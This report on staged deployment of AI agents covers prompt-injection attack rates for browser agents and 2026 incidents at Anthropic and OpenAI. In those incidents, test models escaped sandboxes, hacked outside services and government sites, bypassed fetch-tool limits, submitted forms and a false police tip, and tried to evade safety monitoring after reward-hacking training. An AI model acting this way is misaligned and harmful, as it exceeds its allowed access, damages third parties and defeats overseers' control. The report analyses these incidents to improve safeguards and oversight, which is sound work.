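| Date | Who had access | Attack success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | No new figure |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | No new figure |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5 |
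| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | No new figure |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | 0% to 0.3% with the newest models |

The rates come from three different tests, so they don't measure a steady improvement. The comparison within the November test, which gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment, is more informative. With Opus 4.5, 7.6% of attacks got past the original safeguards and 1.4% got past the improved ones. Anthropic cited this progress in its decision to widen access, but warned that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

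Anthropic relaxed other limits as it added users. From November, a user could approve a plan once and let Claude carry it out. In the general release, a classifier approves actions it classifies as safe, unless the user turns this off. Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission. A purchasing department would find it hard to follow all of Anthropic's advice on using the extension at work. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* recommends it for internal dashboards and vendor portals, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using it on work accounts with sensitive company data.

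In August 2025 Anthropic said it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but it didn't name a figure. Three weeks later it gave access to ten times as many users. The new users arrived on 29 September together with a new default model and the ability to work across browser tabs, and the default model changed again on 15 October. If hijacks had become more common that autumn, Anthropic would have had trouble identifying which change was responsible. The manufacturer can avoid this problem by keeping the same model and tools throughout a stage.

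Brave moved more cautiously. Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reports that Brave released its browsing agent in December 2025 only in Nightly, its testing build. Testers had to turn the agent on through an experimental setting, and Brave doubled its rewards for reports of security flaws in it. By 5 May 2026 Brave had extended the agent to all its release channels, but still as an opt-in feature for early testing.

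Brave's agent runs in a separate browser profile that doesn't contain the user's existing logins. Like removing the price database in stage 2, this reduces what a hijacked agent can reach. A user can undo the protection by logging in to a shop inside the agent's profile, which keeps its data between sessions, according to Brave's help page. Because Brave promises not to log or retain users' conversations, it depends largely on testers to report attacks. Its announcement includes neither an attack success rate nor a standard for ending the early-testing stage.

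### Changes that void earlier evidence

Because the safety case covers only one exact version of the assistant, later changes can void part of the evidence. The manufacturer can often limit the retest to that part:

| Change | Evidence it voids | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | How often attacks succeed, and how well the monitor reads the agent's behaviour | Fresh attacks and staged hijacks |
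| A new tool beside the old one | The claim that data can't get out | Whether testers can get data out by combining the tools |
| A changed tool description | Which tools the agent chooses, and when | Ordinary jobs and fresh attacks |
| New data within reach | The estimated loss per hijack | The estimate, and then the attack rate it requires |
| A newly published attack | How often attacks succeed | The new attack, adapted to this agent |

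A new model doesn't change which requests the database refuses, so the manufacturer can keep that result. New data can require much more testing, even if the assistant is no easier to hijack. Suppose someone gives the assistant a folder of contracts that includes one competitor's prices, and the loss per hijack rises from $2,000 to $20,000. The earlier calculation then requires about 120 clean attempts instead of 11.

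Anthropic's general release shows how much a new set of attacks can change test results. No attack in the company's original browser test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic replaced that test with stronger attacks from professional testers, which succeeded 3.8% of the time when they reached the same model. The older Opus 4.5, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, failed 16.7% of the time on the new test, compared with the 1.4% Anthropic reported that month. The two tests used different settings, so the twelvefold difference is only a rough guide, but a company that had approved the extension because of the 1.4% figure would have needed to reconsider.

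A new attack may also bypass the model. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension* describes a mistake in ordinary code that let any other browser extension send commands to Claude's. Testing with hostile web pages would not reveal this mistake.

Small technical changes can matter too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* tested 13 models by asking them to summarise pages containing planted instructions. The models followed those instructions up to 8% of the time when the page arrived as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when it kept its structure. An engineer who simplified the fetch tool's output to save money could therefore make the assistant several times easier to hijack without changing its model, tools or data.

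Such a change may go unnoticed unless software checks for it. Each morning, a program could compare the model version, tool descriptions, permissions and page format with the approved record, and disable web fetching if anything differs. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency similarly recommends monitoring changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations. In the hypothetical procurement case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only at first deployment, and other agents later came to rely on its output. The manufacturer should therefore also retest if another system starts acting on the assistant's output.

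### Who decides, and how fast the tool can stop

One named person should decide whether the tool moves to the next stage. That person shouldn't be the head of purchasing, who benefits from the saved staff time, or one of the engineers, who want their repair to work. The finance director might be a good choice, since a theft of prices would count against their budget. Whoever challenged the safety case should keep the power to refuse. Anyone on the team should be able to switch the tool off, but only the named person should be able to switch it back on. The assistant should have no say in which of its actions need approval.

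The record of each decision should contain:

- the exact model, tools, tool descriptions, limits and data within reach
- the criteria, and the date on which someone wrote them
- every test result, including failures and abandoned tests
- who approved the decision, any exceptions they allowed, and when the approval expires

The assistant's activity logs should be in a system that it can't write to. Otherwise a hijacked assistant could erase the evidence.

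In general use, the assistant fetches about 120 pages in a working hour. If switching off web fetching requires a support request that takes a day, the assistant will read about 950 more pages first. The switch should therefore be in the software that runs the tools, which can refuse the next call within seconds, because a message telling the model to stop works only if the model obeys it. A switch can't recall a sent email, but if the software holds each reply for ten minutes before sending it, the team can cancel the last few.

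Before restarting the assistant, the team should clear its context and notes, where a planted instruction may remain, and restore the last version known to be safe. Buyers should keep looking up some delivery times themselves so that work can continue while the tool is off. If nobody remembers how to do this, people will hesitate to turn the tool off.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want unexpected behaviour to trigger automatic cuts in an agent's permissions. For the purchasing assistant, a false alarm that stops web fetching for a day would cost about $760 in staff time, which is small compared with a $200,000 hijack but substantial compared with a $2,000 one. With the limits in place, the manufacturer could reserve automatic shutdown for clear signs of a hijack, such as a request for a competitor's price, and have a person review other unexpected behaviour within the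 hour.

### The pressure to restore early

In the third stage, the assistant handles 5% of traffic and saves the manufacturer about $800 a month instead of $16,000, so each month costs about $15,200 in lost savings. The head of purchasing can see that loss in the accounts, but any hijack the stage prevents doesn't appear there, which creates pressure to end the stage early. Planted pages ease that pressure by shortening the stage to about a month.

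Pressure can also affect how people interpret a test. Suppose the monitor stops 59 of the 60 staged hijacks, and someone argues that the missed one was unrealistic and shouldn't count. Forgiving a miss, even for a plausible reason, makes the test easier to pass. A monitor that misses 5% of attacks has a 4.6% chance of catching all 60, but a 19% chance of approval if the manufacturer forgives one miss. Repeating the test until the monitor passes has a similar effect, with about a 13% chance of a perfect score within three tries.

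The manufacturer can prevent this by writing the criteria before the test begins. It should specify the number of attacks, what counts as a miss, how many misses are acceptable, and what makes a test invalid, such as a page that never loaded. The testers should discard invalid tests before they see the monitor's results. Under criteria like these, catching 59 out of 60 attacks is a failure. If the missed attack really was unrealistic, the named decision-maker can change the criteria for the next test and record the reason.

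Written criteria also protect against endless delay. A security specialist who would be blamed for a leak but gets no credit for saving staff time can always ask for one more test. If the assistant meets the criteria, the decision-maker should either move it to the next stage or record a specific reason for keeping it where it is.

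## What developers withheld, and what they restored

OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed capabilities from their own agents and then had to decide whether to restore them. In 2025 the concern was prompt injection in products. In 2026 it was overstepping by models still in training or testing, some of which broke into outside organisations' systems without an attacker directing them.

The table compares the main decisions. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, and a frontier model is one of a developer's most advanced models.

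| What the developer withheld | Why | What changed | Published evidence | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access for Codex, May 2025 | Prompt injection | Users can limit the sites and types of request | An explanation of the risks beside the setting | Optional access, from June 2025 |
| Memory in ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Prompt injection | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's hacking evaluations, July 2026 | Overstepping | Stronger isolation, a blocking monitor, rules for outside testers | A list of the measures and a review of transcripts | Internal and external evaluations, by 31 August |
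| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, summer 2026 | Overstepping | A blocking monitor and manual reviews | An experiment on what flawed environments teach a model | Most of the training, by 31 August |
| Live internet in all Anthropic's internal evaluations, 9 October 2026 | Overstepping and mistakes | New blocking tools, some evaluations moved offline | The tools blocked every reported case | Nothing reported in October |
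| Some OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Overstepping | New security protocols | A description of the protocols | Training, after two weeks, with the largest run later |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | Overstepping | Software patches and tighter network limits | A summary of attacks on its own defences | Training, on 1 October |
| Live internet in OpenAI's frontier training, 2026 | Overstepping | A stored copy of the web replaced it | The same summary | Nothing, as of 18 November |

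A low hijacking rate would be good evidence for restoring the first two capabilities, but it would be little evidence for restoring the others, because nobody had hijacked the models in those cases.

### Codex and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched Codex, its coding agent, in May 2025 without internet access, and let users turn access on in June. By February 2026 the settings included an allowlist and a choice of request types, with an "Elevated Risk" label beside them. OpenAI had restored limited access and left the decision to the user. A programmer who needs a library from one site understands that need better than OpenAI does, but usually can't estimate as well how often a hostile page would hijack the agent.

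OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse and act on websites, in July 2025 with its memory turned off, because a hostile page might extract remembered facts that the user had not mentioned in the current session. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since turned memory on for the agent.

Network access and memory need different tests. A developer can test network access by planting text on a page and watching for data leaving during the same session. Testing memory also requires planting an instruction in one session and checking whether the agent acts on it days later. Chu's survey found no benchmark for such attacks as late as April 2026, so a developer would have had to build its own.

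### Anthropic's hacking evaluations

Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on 23 July 2026, and by 31 August it had resumed them internally and with outside testers. The models in these evaluations run without some of the usual safeguards so that testers can measure what they can do. The Next Web reports that all four break-ins Anthropic eventually found took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one defence, the configuration of the test environment, so little else could stop the models when someone misconfigured it.

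On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. A correct configuration would not have prevented those actions. Sealing a sandbox properly keeps a model off the internet, but it doesn't show how the model would behave if it were deliberately given access.

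Before resuming its internal evaluations, Anthropic added the classifier that blocks escape attempts and moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It also ran monitors over recent transcripts and found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had used various configuration errors, but none of those errors led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

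Anthropic asked its outside testers to follow a set of practices as well:

- Run the evaluation without internet access by default, and check the configuration every time.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, offline and under close human supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task is solvable.
- State which targets and actions are within scope.
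- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves that scope.

The third practice addresses a cause of overstepping that a test for hijacks would miss. An agent often looks for a workaround when a target is offline or a task can't be finished. The manufacturer could test its purchasing assistant for this by taking a supplier's delivery page offline and asking for the delivery time. The assistant should report that the page is unavailable, rather than guess a date or search old emails unrelated to the order.

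Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. The manufacturer should likewise tell the assistant not to write to anyone except the supplier, even if the manufacturer believes the email tool can't reach anyone else.

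For evaluations that can't work offline, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to establish whether the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. That is a sensible condition for live access, because it requires the tester to be able to stop such a run, not just find it later. But Anthropic doesn't say in its post how many runs a tester would have to halt, or give the new classifier's miss rate on escape attempts it hadn't seen before.

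### How Anthropic readmitted training environments

Reinforcement learning trains models in artificial settings called environments. A flawed environment may reward cheating, known as reward hacking. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the break-ins by teaching models to pursue a task regardless of harm.

Anthropic had already tried to remove them. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt their underlying software. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and each of these had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run. This decision is the closest in the table's period to the written criteria the manufacturer needs, because every environment faced the same requirement and was excluded by default.

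Human reviewers still relaxed the requirement by dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic responded by tightening the grounds for dismissing a warning.

After the break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It built a version of its classifier for training, designed so that models would not learn to evade it. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, but it kept some high-risk environments off until a person could review them and others until it had a better classifier.

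It also ran an experiment to check its explanation. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. They then put it through simulated hacking exercises in which another language model supplied the results of every tool call, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

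The experiment is good evidence that heavy exposure to flawed environments can cause severe overstepping, but it is weaker evidence about the models Anthropic releases, whose training contains far fewer such environments. Anthropic also says that cheating in training isn't the only cause. Whatever the cause, a company that buys access to a model can't fix its training, so it can only limit the agent's tools and test how the agent behaves when a task gets difficult.

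Anthropic applied exit criteria to its staff too. Starting in the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports. Anthropic says most had done so by early summer, but its post did not list the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

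### The October cutoff

On 9 October Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after a wider review of transcripts found more unauthorised actions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that some of these actions affected websites of US federal, state and local agencies, and that Anthropic had briefed the White House. The company said that, to its knowledge, none of the cases involved customer data or its internal systems.

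Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. In one evaluation, Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool and ran commands on the university's server to complete its calculations. In two other cases, models obtained public data that the agencies normally charge for.

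Other cases look more like mistakes. An evaluator told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to stop before submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and did not mean to deceive anyone.

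A browser tool that blocked form submissions would have prevented all three, whatever the model believed or intended. An evaluation that measures only how well a model fills in a form doesn't require the model to be able to submit it.

The police department said its system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but the department still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. This delay is a strong argument for the cutoff, since Anthropic could hardly claim to have these evaluations under control when it took that long to notice that a model had sent a tip during one.

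Several models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, also got round a limit that Anthropic had placed on some of its fetch tools. According to Search Engine Journal, the limit was meant to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. The models bypassed this defence without having been hijacked, apparently because it interfered with their work. Anthropic's experience suggests that the manufacturer should test each limit on the fetch tool with awkward but legitimate tasks as well as with hostile pages, because an attacker may be able to use any workaround the assistant finds while helping a buyer.

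Anthropic says it will keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. In the meantime, it has ended some public evaluations or moved them offline. Its new detection tools blocked every reported case, but only in a replay. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic plans to move its internal agents to central infrastructure with stronger isolation and to check them more often. The company also acknowledges that its training in good behaviour is still insufficient for web search and computer use. This matters to anyone deploying agents with those tools, although Anthropic's released products have safeguards that its test models may lack.

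### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code, and it paused some training for two weeks. When it announced this on 18 August, smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, but its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. It restarted the largest of these on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

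Restoring small runs before large ones is like the manufacturer's plan to restore web fetching for 5% of jobs before the rest. OpenAI similarly paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, then restored part of that use with monitoring.

Over the same months OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training and replaced it with an "offline world", a stored copy of the web where models can still practise searching and browsing. On 20 September a model found a way out through a configuration error. OpenAI paused frontier training again and resumed it on 1 October.

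The date comes from OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. Two wire stories, Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* for Reuters and IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, mistakenly give 2 September. That date would make the pause 29 days long rather than at most 11, and make OpenAI look much more cautious than it was.

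The stored web must already have been in use at the time of the September incident, because OpenAI says the model escaped from it. OpenAI changed the boundary around the stored web before 1 October, though some coverage presents the stored web itself as the company's response to the incident.

OpenAI assigned teams of agents, run by its models with the strongest hacking skills, to attack that boundary and find weaknesses. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the effort used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including Linux.

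OpenAI's offline training system still needed a few outside connections for logging, measurement and identity-checking services. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services, which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI also says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit without its monitors noticing. Both statements can be true if the routes existed but using them would have raised an alarm. OpenAI's argument for resuming training therefore depended on its monitors as well as its network limits. The company has since patched the flaws and tightened those limits.

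This is much better evidence than a replay. Like the test in which the manufacturer's tester takes the place of the language model, it assumes that the agent will try to get out and measures what it can reach. But it may soon be out of date, because a new frontier model may be better at breaking OpenAI's limits. Changing the purchasing assistant's model, by contrast, wouldn't affect which requests the price database rejects. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI says its monitors catch every current attempt to get past its security but accepts that stronger models may find new weaknesses.

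OpenAI has dealt with this by reserving computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences, and by making large-scale attacks of this kind part of the safety cases used to decide whether training can go ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also says the July incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough to contain a highly capable model.

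Frontier training still had no live internet access on 18 November, when OpenAI published that account. OpenAI had resumed the work within days or weeks while still withholding the riskiest capability. The stored web probably made this easier. OpenAI had earlier said that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. A deployer under pressure to restore a tool should look for a similar substitute. For the purchasing assistant, this might be a nightly copy of suppliers' delivery pages.

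*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on a stricter measure, physically disconnecting data centres from the internet. He said research teams would then have to work at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would justify that. TechCentral.ie reports OpenAI's view that complete isolation isn't currently feasible because some monitoring and testing require outside connections.

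### What would justify live access

According to IANS, OpenAI's policy will remain until safeguards improve enough to "justify broader internet access". OpenAI says that alignment research (work on making models behave as intended), monitoring, and the security of internet infrastructure currently fall short. It directly controls only the first two. If it waited for the world's websites to become secure, it might never restore access, so OpenAI needs to explain how better monitoring could make up for weak websites.

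Restoring live access also requires quantitative evidence of safety, and frontier training involves so many runs that even a very low rate of harm matters. As a hypothetical example, if a model with live access takes a seriously harmful action once in a million runs, a developer that carries out 10 million runs should expect about ten such incidents. By the rule of three, the developer would need 3 million independent runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million. Even then, it could expect up to ten incidents over the 10 million runs.

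A developer can't safely collect all that evidence on the live internet, since each failure might harm someone. It can run the tests offline, but must then assume the model would behave the same way online. These limits make it important to have a monitor that blocks harmful actions. If the monitor stops 99% of them and works equally well on the worst cases, it cuts the expected number of incidents from ten to 0.1. Testers can measure that rate with a few hundred staged attempts, though only for the kinds of attempt they think of.

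Neither company has published a threshold of this kind. Anthropic's condition for ending its October cutoff, that its safeguards be reliable, also lacks one. The companies may have private thresholds, and developers have some reason to keep details of their defences secret. But an attacker would learn very little from a required miss rate or the number of clean runs a model has to complete.

### The case for independent verification

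Conrad Stosz, who works on AI governance, has called for independent verification of the companies' safeguards, and the record of 2026 supports him. In most of these cases, the company that had the incident also investigated it, chose and tested the remedy, and decided when to resume. Anthropic and OpenAI both appear to have acted in good faith but still overestimated their defences. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, and a model got out of OpenAI's training environment in September after the company had already strengthened it.

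Singh reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, three weeks after training resumed. The findings show that OpenAI's own enormous search had missed some vulnerabilities. They don't prove that it resumed training too early, because Singh doesn't say how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

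OpenAI also works with government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It says this work includes testing whole products for security problems and passing on the results quickly. Such testing is voluntary, and a company that can choose its testers or end the arrangement has more influence over the result than an audited company normally would.

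OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. This provides some separation and is better than leaving the decisions to the engineers, but the reviewers still belong to an organisation that loses money during a pause.

Independent verification has drawbacks. Examiners need access to systems and transcripts that would be valuable to an attacker, few people have the necessary skills, and a slow review might delay an urgent repair. These are reasons to let a company restore a small, well-contained capability on its own authority, but to require an outside check before it restores live internet access. Mistakes there affect third parties such as the Philadelphia police department, which had no say in whether Claude should be able to submit forms on its website.

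### Whether offline training postpones the problem

Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, has raised a different objection, which is that agents kept offline by developers must still be made safe online. People buy agents to search live websites, send messages and change records. If a model first uses the live internet when it reaches employees or customers, keeping it offline earlier has only delayed the risk.

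OpenAI's account of its safeguards partly supports this objection. During training, when the company is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. As a model gets broader access in deployment, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. It therefore lowers the strongest barrier at about the point where the model starts working with real accounts. A stored web page also can't show what happens when the agent submits a form or a website changes in response to its actions.

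OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. They also run in huge numbers, sometimes on tasks that reward persistence or with reduced safeguards. Keeping them offline prevents harm when they are most likely to cause it. A released model normally has more safeguards, and its developer can extend access gradually.

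Both points hold if offline work is only the first stage. The plan for the purchasing assistant also starts with copies of websites, but the manufacturer needs the later stages to learn how the assistant behaves on live pages. A developer could do the same with a frontier model by letting it read a few consenting organisations' websites under a monitor that can stop it, long before it can submit forms or log in anywhere. OpenAI's three stages allow for something similar, since employees use a model before the public does. Von Arx's objection matters most for the stage between a stored copy of the web and an employee's real accounts, and the companies have published little about how they test a model at that stage.
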